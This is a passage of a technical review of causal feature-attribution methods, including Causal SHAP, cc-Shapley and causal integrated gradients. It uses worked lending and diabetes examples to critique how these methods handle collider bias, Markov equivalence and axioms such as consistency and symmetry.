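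The tests make mistakes on real samples. The user has to choose a significance level, and a stricter one usually leaves fewer links. The original algorithm can also produce a different graph when the dataset's columns are reordered. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) describes running it on 5,361 genes measured in 63 yeast samples, with the columns shuffled 25 times. Each run found roughly 5,000 links, but only about 2,000 of them appeared in almost every run. A later version, PC-stable, finds the same links whatever the column order.

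Collinearity can also cause PC to delete too many lines. Suppose a dataset contains both gross and net pay, with a correlation close to 1. Once either is fixed, the other adds almost no information about schooling. In a modest sample, schooling may therefore test as independent of each pay variable given the other. PC would then delete both lines and leave schooling unconnected to pay.

### Markov equivalence

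If schooling and income are the only variables, PC cannot orient the line between them. Either direction implies that the two are correlated, and there is no third variable to test. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent and form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they have the same lines and the same step-3 patterns.

More data would not help, since even a perfect discovery algorithm can find only the class. For the original lending model, f = x₂, the causal Shapley values of schooling and income are either 0.4 and 0.6 or 0 and 1, and we cannot tell from the data which pair is correct.

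*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) reports that, for small graphs, each class contains fewer than four graphs on average. But if every variable is linked to every other, a class with n variables contains n! graphs. Five features with no independences among them could have 120 possible graphs, so a tightly correlated group is the hardest case for discovery.

Extra assumptions can settle the direction. LiNGAM can orient every arrow if the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (Bucur, 2025) cites a study of a tunnel-boring machine that used a version of LiNGAM to get a complete graph for causal Shapley values. LiNGAM would not work for the lending example, where everything is Gaussian.

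### From the graph to an attribution

IDA stands for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent", where a DAG is a causal graph without loops. For each graph in the equivalence class, IDA regresses the outcome on a feature and that feature's direct causes. If that graph is correct, the feature's coefficient is its total effect on the outcome. The result is a list of possible effects for each feature.

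Suppose loan repayment comes after both schooling and income, and rises by one unit for each unit of income. The effect of schooling on repayment is then 0.8 if schooling causes income, and 0 if income causes schooling. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) ranks variables by the smallest absolute value among their possible effects, here 0, because the true effect must be at least that large. Ng and colleagues instead use the mean effect for each arrow. For the arrow from schooling to income, the mean of 0.8 and 0 is 0.4, which is wrong under both graphs.

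Causal SHAP uses the graph in the value function, which has the same do-operator as in causal Shapley values, and uses the estimated effects elsewhere. If a missing feature has no causes in the graph, the software draws it from its overall distribution. Otherwise, the software draws it from a Gaussian distribution centred on a linear prediction from its causes. This requires every line in the graph to have a direction, but Ng and colleagues give no rule for lines that PC leaves undirected.

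The estimated effects supply a weight for each feature. If Wᵢ is feature i's total effect on the outcome, added up over all causal paths, its weight is

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|.

Ng and colleagues write this weight inside the Shapley sum, but it is the same for every coalition and so simply multiplies the causal Shapley value φᵢ. They then rescale the results so that they add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

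Causal SHAP value of i = γᵢφᵢ × [ f(x) − E f(X) ] / Σⱼ γⱼφⱼ.

In the lending example, if the analyst knows that schooling causes income, the effects on repayment are 0.8 for schooling and 1 for income. Multiplying these by the causal Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.32 and 0.6, which rescale to about 0.35 and 0.65. This weighting counts the effect of schooling on income twice, because that effect had already determined the 0.4.

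### Which properties survive

Ng and colleagues aim to show that Causal SHAP keeps three properties that Lundberg and Lee proved for SHAP. One is local accuracy, also called efficiency, which the rescaling guarantees.

Another property is missingness, which in Causal SHAP means that a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on it heavily. This differs from the dummy axiom, which gives zero to features that add nothing to any coalition.

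The third is the consistency axiom. Ng and colleagues prove that it holds for the weighted values before rescaling, but wrongly say it is easy to see that it also holds afterwards. In one counterexample, two independent features a and b each have an average of 0, and their effects on the outcome are 3 and 1, so their weights are ¾ and ¼. For an input of 1 on both, the model f = a + 3b gives each feature a Causal SHAP value of 2. If the model changes to f = a + b, the value of a falls to 1.5, even though a still adds exactly 1 to every coalition.

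Symmetry also fails, since a and b contribute equally to the second model but get 1.5 and 0.5. Shapley's theorem implies that any rule other than the Shapley value violates at least one of the four axioms.

The rescaling can reverse the signs. Suppose f = a + b and the input is a = −1 and b = 2, so the prediction is 1. The weighted values are −0.75 and 0.5, which add up to −0.25. Rescaling them to add up to 1 means multiplying by −4, so a gets 3 and b gets −2. Feature a lowered the prediction but now appears to have raised it. If the weighted values added up to zero, the formula would divide by zero.

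### Tests on synthetic data

Ng and colleagues built two datasets with known causal graphs, each with 800 training and 200 test records. In one, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on cancer. They compared Causal SHAP with five alternatives, including on-manifold SHAP, which estimates conditional values, and Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph. They computed the reference values by applying SHAP only to features that have a causal path to the outcome and that no other feature influences.

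| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Independent SHAP | 3.95 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| asymmetric Shapley values | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 | 1.40 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 | 2.16 |
| on-manifold SHAP | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.54 |

The error column shows the root mean squared error for smoking and stress, recalculated from the attributions. The figures Ng and colleagues report as root mean squared errors are sums of squared errors, apart from a small discrepancy for Shapley Flow. The methods rank in the same order on either measure.

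Causal SHAP is clearly closest to the reference, but the reference comes from an analysis that left out coffee. Kernel SHAP's value of 1.95 for coffee suggests that the full model uses it as a proxy for smoking and stress. Causal SHAP's value of zero may suit someone who wants to know the causes of cancer, but it would not show an auditor that the model raises a patient's predicted risk because she drinks coffee.

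In the other dataset, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which affects both cardiovascular risk and mental health. Causal SHAP again had the lowest error, about 1.0 against 1.3 for Shapley Flow, and correctly gave mental health an attribution of zero. It was less accurate than on the previous dataset, though, giving sleep 2.24 when the reference value was 3.64. The comparison left out body mass index, the only direct cause of risk among the features.

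Both graphs are also easy cases for PC. Each has two independent causes of a shared effect, and the four steps above can orient every arrow. The equivalence class then contains a single graph, so neither experiment tests what happens when the data don't determine an arrow's direction.

### The insertion test

The true attributions are unknown for real data, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test, which adds features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and measures how well the model predicts at each step. A ranking scores well if the model needs only the top few features to predict well. One of their measures was the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

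The experiments used random forests on two medical datasets. One covered irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), with 31 features and 74 people in the test set. The other covered colorectal cancer, with 21 features and 4,580 people. The table shows the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | IBS | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
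| on-manifold SHAP | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |
| Independent SHAP | 0.8527 ± 0.0326 | 0.5886 ± 0.0337 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.8274 ± 0.0359 | 0.5868 ± 0.0262 |
| asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8225 ± 0.0356 | 0.6177 ± 0.0170 |

Causal SHAP ranks first in both columns, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.0005 for IBS and 0.0008 for colorectal cancer. If the runs were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 0.015 and 0.011, many times larger than the differences themselves. Comparing the methods run by run might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report run-by-run differences. On the other two measures for IBS, on-manifold SHAP leads by similarly tiny amounts. The results show no detectable difference between Causal SHAP and the best non-causal methods.

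The gaps to the weakest methods are larger, about 0.04, or roughly two standard errors. Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values also used causal information from PC and IDA, and Ng and colleagues suggest that Causal SHAP makes better use of it. However, Kernel SHAP used no causal information and beat those two methods on both datasets.

Rankings that put good predictors first score well on an insertion test whether or not those predictors are causes, so the test doesn't measure causal correctness. In the synthetic lung cancer data, risk has a correlation of about 0.82 with coffee and about 0.72 with smoking, if the stated spreads are standard deviations. Coffee is the best single predictor because it reflects both smoking and stress. A method that ranked coffee first could therefore score better on this dataset, even though Causal SHAP is meant to prevent that mistake.

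Causal discovery can be fast relative to computing the attributions. On the IBS data, PC took 0.26 seconds and IDA took 1.56 seconds, while the attributions took about six minutes.

### Reporting every admissible answer

In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026) keep the equivalence class of graphs instead of reducing it to one set of strengths. They compute causal Shapley values for the graphs in the class and give the user all the results. They leave the Shapley formula unchanged, without added weights.

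For f = x₂, the list has two entries, and income ranks first in both. For f = x₂ + 0.3x₁, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 0.7 and 0.6 under one causal direction, and 0.18 and 1.12 under the other. The ranking therefore depends on a direction that cannot be determined from the data, and reporting a single set of attributions would hide that dependence.

The list could take a lot of computation if the class is large. Roos and colleagues propose two methods for estimating it efficiently, which rely on some graphs implying the same distribution after an intervention.

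In their tests on synthetic and real data, the explanations matched the true causal effects better than Shapley values that ignore causal relations. Even when the algorithm had learned the wrong equivalence class, their explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional Shapley values were in most settings.

This is encouraging, because discovery from real samples will often go wrong. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which covers a related method, leaves sensitivity to a wrong graph for future work. But "on average" and "in most settings" mean that some individual explanations can still be worse than the standard ones, and a user with real data can't check whether theirs is one of them. The benefit must also come largely from arrows whose direction the data can determine. With only schooling and income, and f = x₂, the two entries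 on the list are the conditional and marginal answers.

### Hidden common causes

The PC algorithm assumes that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. Suppose family background explains the whole correlation between schooling and income, but the lender has no record of it. PC still connects schooling and income and allows the same two directions as before, although neither variable causes the other. For f = x₂ + 0.3x₁, the true causal Shapley values are 0.3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which are not on the list.

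Ng and colleagues assume no hidden variables, and they plan to replace PC with the FCI algorithm, an adaptation that allows for them. The PyPI page for their software, *Fast Causal SHAP*, already lists FCI as a possible source of graphs, but the input file it describes contains one mean effect for each directed pair of variables and no entry for a hidden cause. In their abstract, Roos and colleagues mention wrongly learned classes but not hidden causes, which can produce such errors. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) does allow for hidden causes in the graphs learned to explain a model.

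Allowing for hidden causes makes the answer less definite. With only schooling and income, FCI could not rule out an arrow in either direction or a hidden cause. The correlation could also come partly from an arrow and partly from a hidden cause, in any proportion, so the admissible attributions would form a continuous range rather than a list of two.

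## cc-Shapley: removing importance created by colliders

Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026) trace this problem to colliders and propose a new kind of attribution, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), to remove it.

A collider is a variable that two arrows in a causal graph point to, such as income when schooling and inheritances both raise it. The two causes may be unrelated in the population but correlated among people with the same value of the collider, an effect called collider bias. For example, among people with the same income, those with large inheritances tend to have less schooling, because either one helps explain the income.

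Collider bias explains why some features are suppressors. A suppressor usually means a feature that doesn't predict the outcome by itself but improves predictions when combined with another feature. Martin and Haufe use the word more broadly, for any feature connected to the outcome by a path containing a collider, even if the feature also predicts the outcome by itself.

### The breakfast example

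In Martin and Haufe's main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The patient has ignored an instruction not to eat breakfast. The reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrates eaten, in grams, and U is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Carbohydrate intake has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes raise it.

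Suppose the reading is 130 after 60 g of carbohydrates. The expected reading is 85 + 24 = 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The actual reading is 21 above the first figure and 19 below the second, so it fits diabetes slightly better. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two likelihoods is exp[(21² − 19²) / 200], or about 1.49. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds of diabetes, 15 to 85, to give odds of 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. The same calculation for other breakfasts gives very different answers:

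| Carbohydrates | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Likelihood ratio at G = 130 | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 898 | 99% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 1.49 | 21% |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.0025 | 0.04% |

A large breakfast is enough to explain a reading of 130, but after a small breakfast, diabetes is by far the most likely reason for it.

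Martin and Haufe calculate Shapley values from the expected real outcome, v(S) = E[Y | S], instead of the expected prediction. These equal conditional Shapley values if the model outputs the true probability of diabetes. Carbohydrates contribute nothing when added first, but adding them second changes the probability from 17.7% (for a reading of 130 after an unknown breakfast) to the value in the table. Their Shapley value is therefore ½ (0.994 − 0.177) = 0.41 after 20 g and ½ (0.0004 − 0.177) = −0.09 after 100 g. Someone who plotted these values for many patients could easily conclude that a breakfast rich in carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

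### Observing one feature and intervening on the others

If the doctor uses a drip to hold the patient's glucose at exactly 130, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes or breakfast. Under do(G = 130), the probability of diabetes is therefore 15% whatever the patient ate.

Martin and Haufe build this idea into their definition. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context of the features in S is

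E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

and the cc-Shapley value of Xⱼ is the average of this difference over all contexts S, with the usual Shapley weights. The analyst observes the feature being scored but intervenes on the context.

The only path between carbohydrates (C) and diabetes (Y) is C → G ← Y, where glucose (G) is a collider. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it or one of its effects. Observing G therefore opens the path, but intervening on G removes both arrows, so no path remains and carbohydrates get a cc-Shapley value of exactly zero.

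Martin and Haufe prove in general that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the causal graph has no open path between the feature and the outcome. An intervention only removes arrows from the graph, so it cannot open a blocked path. The feature therefore stays independent of the outcome in every context, and every term in the average is zero. The result extends to any feature that is statistically independent of the outcome, provided that the graph is "faithful", meaning that every independence in the data comes from the arrows in the graph and not from a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

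The cc-Shapley values do not generally add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient who ate 20 g, glucose gets 0.44 and carbohydrates get 0, but the patient's risk is 0.84 above average. The totals differ because a coalition no longer has a single value. With both features known, the expected outcome is 0.99 if the analyst is scoring glucose and has intervened on carbohydrates, but 0.15 if the roles are reversed. The method thus keeps Shapley's weights but has no single value function, so the uniqueness theorem no longer applies. Martin and Haufe regard the unequal treatment as essential, since treating both features alike is what gave carbohydrates credit.

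The calculation requires a causal graph with no hidden common causes. The analyst first models each variable from its direct causes, which gives a simulator of the data. For each context, the simulator then draws the context features without regard to their causes and generates the other variables from their direct causes. Finally, the analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the context and another to predict it from the context plus the feature being scored. Ten features have 5,120 combinations of feature and context, so the method as it stands suits only small problems.

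### How cc-Shapley differs from causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values also use the do-operator, but they apply it to both the scored feature and the context, and they explain the model's prediction instead of the real outcome. Both differences matter in the breakfast example. The table assumes the model outputs the true probability of diabetes and that the reading is 130. Each pair lists carbohydrates first and glucose second.

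| Method | After 20 g | After 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| conditional Shapley | 0.41, 0.44 | −0.09, −0.06 |
| causal Shapley | 0.31, 0.54 | −0.19, 0.04 |
| cc-Shapley | 0, 0.44 | 0, −0.06 |

Causal Shapley values make the large breakfast look even more protective than conditional ones do. Martin and Haufe call this negative relevance false. It is false as a claim about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, which predicts a lower risk when more carbohydrates are entered with the same glucose reading.

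Explaining the real outcome instead of the prediction would not be enough to fix causal Shapley values. If the analyst still intervened on the feature being scored, both features would get zero, since neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes in this example. Glucose is a symptom, so it provides information about diabetes only when it is observed rather than set by an intervention.

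A cc-Shapley value is therefore not the effect of an intervention on the feature. In the lending example, suppose loan repayment rises by one unit for each unit of income and depends on nothing else, and the applicant again scores 1 on schooling and income. If schooling causes income, the cc-Shapley values are 0.4 for schooling and 0.6 for income, the same as the conditional and causal values. If income causes schooling, the cc-Shapley values are 0.4 and 1, while the causal values are 0 and 1. Schooling keeps its 0.4 because it predicts repayment when nothing else is known, although changing it would not affect repayment. The cc-Shapley values then total 1.4, more than the one unit of credit available. So cc-Shapley removes importance that comes from colliders, but a feature can still get credit as a proxy for another.

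Asymmetric Shapley values also give carbohydrates zero in the breakfast example if the model is optimal, because the causal order puts breakfast before glucose. Martin and Haufe object that these values treat symptoms inconsistently. Suppose diabetes raises glucose, which in turn affects a second measurement. The asymmetric method always adds glucose first, so the second measurement gets no credit, even though it is a useful sign of diabetes by itself. But a remote cause of diabetes that acted through glucose would get credit. Every cc-Shapley value avoids this inconsistency by including a term with no context.

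### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe first checked the method on the breakfast example, fitting boosted decision trees to three million simulated patients. The apparent benefit of carbohydrates disappeared, as the theorem implies.

For a broader test, they generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome, and drew 30,000 records from each. They then compared the regression coefficient of one feature, X₁, in three cases: with X₁ as the only predictor, with the observed values of X₂ added to the regression, and after an intervention on X₂. In systems where X₂ acted mainly as a collider, adding its observed values usually moved the coefficient far from its one-feature value. Intervening on X₂ left the coefficient almost unchanged. The paper shows this in scatter plots and gives no summary statistics.

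In this test, a version of LiNGAM learned the graphs from the data. The simulated systems met all of LiNGAM's assumptions, which made the graphs easier to learn. The test also covered only one context feature at a time, not full cc-Shapley values.

In another simulation, conditional Shapley values gave high body mass index (BMI) a negative relevance, as if it protected against diabetes. In the formula that generated the data, BMI raised the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. The other two features were blood glucose and average blood sugar, and the simulated patients were fasting. BMI and diabetes each raised average blood sugar and also affected glucose. As in the breakfast example, if two patients have the same blood sugar, the one with the higher BMI is less likely to have diabetes, because BMI partly explains the reading. With three features, a third of the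 Shapley weight falls on the term with no context, and the other two thirds falls on terms that condition on at least one collider.

The cc-Shapley values for BMI were positive. In this graph, neither glucose nor average blood sugar causes BMI or diabetes, so intervening on them does not change the relation between BMI and diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of BMI therefore equals its importance as the only predictor.

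The one real dataset came from a 2005 study of protein signalling in cells, which also supplied a causal graph. Martin and Haufe used eight proteins, sorted each concentration into three levels, and chose one protein, PKA, as the outcome. They fitted classifiers to predict each protein from its direct causes, used them to simulate 10,000 records, and computed attributions on those records.

| Protein | As a lone predictor | Conditional Shapley | cc-Shapley |
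|---|---|---|---|
| PKC | slightly positive | mixed or negative | slightly positive |
| P38 | differs from conditional Shapley | often negative at high levels | closer to the lone predictor |
| Jnk | similar under all three | similar under all three | similar under all three |

Several colliders lie between PKA and both PKC and P38, so collider bias is a plausible reason for the change, but nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins. Martin and Haufe treat closeness to the one-feature result as a good sign. That would be weak evidence by itself, because a method that ignored all other features would match the one-feature result perfectly. The records also came from their fitted simulator, so any mistake in the published graph would affect the cc-Shapley values without showing up in the comparison.

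### One feature at a time

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is never to condition on other features. Univariate importance does this by subtracting the overall average outcome from the expected outcome given one feature, E[Y | Xⱼ] − E[Y]. It needs no causal graph, and in the breakfast example it gives carbohydrates zero importance.

This line of work began in brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. In one example, a classifier distinguishes two mental states using two measurement channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which reflects only sampling noise. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92, but it gives the second channel twice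 the weight of the first because it uses that channel to cancel noise. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Their remedy replaces each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's output. They call these covariances an activation pattern. In the example, the second channel's covariance is zero. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended it to local explanations of more flexible models.

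The same research group turned the goal into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, defined importance this way and found that many popular methods did poorly on simulated data with suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived formulas for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance (the drop in accuracy when a feature is shuffled) all give the suppressor non-zero importance, but activation patterns do not. Wilming, Kieslich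 and colleagues analyzed only a linear problem and left interactions between features for later work.

Univariate importance fails to capture interactions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, each coded as −1 or 1, and Y = X₁·X₂. Knowing either flip alone leaves the expected outcome at 0, so both features get zero univariate importance, although together they determine Y. (Martin and Haufe code the flips as 0 or 1, but then each feature has a univariate importance of ¼ or −¼.) In cc-Shapley, the term with no context is still zero, but once an intervention has fixed one flip, observing the other reveals the outcome, so each feature gets half of Y.

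Crediting X₁ in this example violates the statistical association property, because X₁ is statistically independent of Y. The paper does not state this drawback explicitly. Martin and Haufe's theorem still holds, because X₁ has an arrow to Y and the independence is a coincidence of the coding, which makes the distribution unfaithful to the graph. But no method can satisfy the property in every case and also credit both features in this example.

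### Should a suppressor get credit?

A doctor who sees a glucose reading of 130 should ask what the patient had for breakfast, and a good model should use the answer. With glucose alone, the best model ranks a randomly chosen patient with diabetes above one without it 97.7% of the time. Adding carbohydrates raises this to 99.8%, which removes about nine tenths of the ranking errors. The model is also very sensitive to the carbohydrate value. If a clerk types 100 g instead of 20 g, the predicted risk at a glucose reading of 130 falls from 99% to 0.04%. An engineer checking the model would see none of this if carbohydrates received an attribution of zero. Janzing and colleagues would have good reason to reject that attribution, because they want attributions to describe how an algorithm's output depends on its inputs.

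Martin and Haufe reply that cc-Shapley does not ignore the suppressor and counts its information towards the feature it helps to clarify. That is true, but it can make that feature's attribution hard to interpret. The average glucose reading is 115, and a reading of 130 is mild evidence of diabetes when breakfast is unknown. For the patient who ate 100 g of carbohydrates, though, cc-Shapley gives glucose −0.06. A doctor who saw an above-average reading apparently lowering the risk, and a zero for carbohydrates, could not tell from these attributions that breakfast was the reason.

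*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that different users need different explanations. A developer who wants to delete unused columns needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute also needs to know whether the model is exploiting a link between the attribute and job performance or using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature, such as a test score. The weight looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose.

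Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Suppose that X₁ = Y − X₂, with X₂ independent of Y. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Its output is therefore statistically independent of X₂, even though X₂ has a weight of 1. Deleting X₂ would still reduce accuracy, so X₂ would appear important in tests that measure this loss. They conclude that such tests cannot show whether an explanation wrongly attributes importance to a suppressor.

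This defence works for someone who wants to learn about the outcome, like the biologist looking for genes linked to a drug response, but it does not make cc-Shapley a tool for auditing a model. Because the definition uses the real outcome, two hospitals with very different diabetes models would get the same cc-Shapley values from the same patient data, even if one model handled breakfast badly. Martin and Haufe note that an analyst can replace Y with the model's output, but they ran no experiments on that version. In the hiring case, a zero for the protected attribute would mean that it carries no information about performance. The model could still give different scores to two applicants who differ only in that attribute, and the regulator would need an explanation of the model itself to find this out.

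## Causal integrated gradients

Methods that average over coalitions become slow or imprecise when a model has hundreds of features, and models of gene activity often have thousands. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds on integrated gradients instead of the Shapley formula. Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks and other differentiable models that needs less computation. The paper's version, CIG, also takes a causal graph and moves credit from features to their causes.

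### Integrated gradients

A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. In a linear model, a feature's gradient times its value is a sensible attribution, but in a nonlinear model it can fail if the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x would get no credit, even though it is the only feature.

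Integrated gradients instead compares the input x with a baseline b, such as an average applicant or a black image. It moves every feature from b to x at the same time, along a straight line. At each small step it multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's change, and it adds up the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

with the gradient taken at the point b + α(x − b). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, each of which covers all the features at once.

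The results can differ from Shapley values even when features are independent. Suppose f is the smaller of two features, the baseline is 0 for both, and the input is 1 and 3. The first feature is smaller throughout the path, so it gets all the credit, whereas Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added and give each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". They argued from axioms that integrated gradients was the natural choice among path-based methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of axioms that uniquely characterize the method.

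The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit because they do not change along the path. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) proposed expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores, mostly by small margins.

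In the lending example, f = x₂ and the applicant scores 1 on both schooling and income. With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 0 to schooling and 1 to income, the same as marginal Shapley values. Other researchers have changed the path for different reasons. For example, Salek and Enguehard (2025) curve it to suit the model's geometry in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*.

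### Passing credit back to causes

Michiels and colleagues write each feature as a function of its parents, meaning the features that directly cause it, plus a residual:

xᵢ = cᵢ(parents of i) + hᵢ(α).

As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i therefore moves for two reasons: its parents move, and so does the part of it that they leave unexplained. The chain rule of calculus separates the two. The attribution of feature i becomes

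Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα,

where the sum runs over the features j that i directly causes. The first term is the direct effect, which counts only the movement of i's own residual (∂xᵢ/∂α). The second is the indirect effect, the credit that i earns by moving the features it causes.

Suppose schooling causes income and accounts for the whole correlation of 0.8. Both features move from 0 to 1, and at every point 0.8 of the rise in income comes from schooling and 0.2 from the residual. With f = x₂, the attributions are

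- schooling: 0 direct + (1 × 0.8 × 1) indirect = 0.8
- income: (1 × 0.2) direct = 0.2.

Michiels and colleagues do not work through this example, but the numbers follow from their formula and equal the asymmetric Shapley values. If income causes schooling, both methods give 0 to schooling and 1 to income. If schooling causes income, then for an applicant with schooling of 1 and average income, CIG gives 0.8 to schooling and −0.8 to income, because her income is 0.8 lower than her schooling predicts.

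The two methods give different results when features interact. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent with mean zero, both inputs are 1, and the arrow from x₁ to x₂ has zero effect. As in the earlier case of a zero-effect arrow, asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to x₂. CIG gives ½ to each feature because both move together and the arrow passes no credit back to x₁. CIG therefore avoids the objection Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, that causes-first orderings never give a cause any credit for its interactions with its effects.

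The input in causal integrated gradients still moves in a straight line, although Michiels and colleagues describe the method as routing the path along the causal graph. The graph only changes how the credit for each step is divided among the features. The method credits a feature with the part of its ordinary integrated gradient that comes from its residual, and credits the rest to its parents. The attributions therefore have the correct total even if the graph is wrong, so completeness can't be used to check the graph.

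The basic formula passes credit back along only one causal arrow. If schooling affects occupation, occupation affects income, and the model uses only income, then income and occupation share the credit and schooling receives none. An extended formula passes credit back along two arrows, but attribution then takes roughly twice as long.

### The surrogate and the lost axiom

The functions cᵢ are unknown for real data, so the analyst fits a surrogate, a second model that predicts each feature from its parents. Michiels and colleagues fit a flexible curve for each arrow in the graph and predict a feature by adding up the curves that lead into it. The slope of a curve gives ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ. This takes less computation when most features have few parents, because there are fewer curves to fit. The surrogate cannot represent interactions between parents, though an analyst could substitute one that does.

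CIG violates the dummy axiom when applied to the model f, because it attributes 0.8 to schooling, which the model does not use. Michiels and colleagues intend this and say the method is not meant for debugging a model. The direct effect of schooling is still 0, as with causal Shapley values.

A second guarantee also weakens. In ordinary integrated gradients, if only one feature differs from the baseline and the prediction changes, that feature must get some credit. Michiels and colleagues prove this only for the direct effect, and the total effect can be zero. Suppose f = x₂ − 0.8x₁ and the applicant has schooling x₁ = 1 and average income x₂ = 0, so the prediction is −0.8. Schooling has a direct effect of −0.8 and an indirect effect of 0.8, so its total is 0, and income gets −0.8 even though it is at its baseline.

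### Comparing attributions with interventions

Sarpong and Commey warn that no standard attribution supports a causal reading without a separate, explicit causal model. In a simulation the causal model is available, so Michiels and colleagues could compare attributions with the effects of interventions. Their yardstick is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the change in the expected output when an intervention moves one feature from its baseline to its actual value:

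CATEᵢ = E[ f | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), other roots ] − E[ f | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), other roots ].

Roots, the features with no parents in the graph, keep this person's values. CATEs don't have to add up to the prediction, so the comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

The benchmark used random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and chains of at most two arrows. Some features depended on their parents linearly, and others through a curve or an interaction. The outcome was a linear combination of a random fifth of the features, plus noise, and the model was a Lasso regression. Michiels and colleagues explained the model's predictions for 100 records in each of five runs.

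For root features, they describe CIG's correlation with the CATE as near-perfect, with slightly lower correlations for causal Shapley values and much lower ones for conditional Shapley values and integrated gradients. They plot the correlations but don't print the values. CIG also had the highest correlation when they included all the features.

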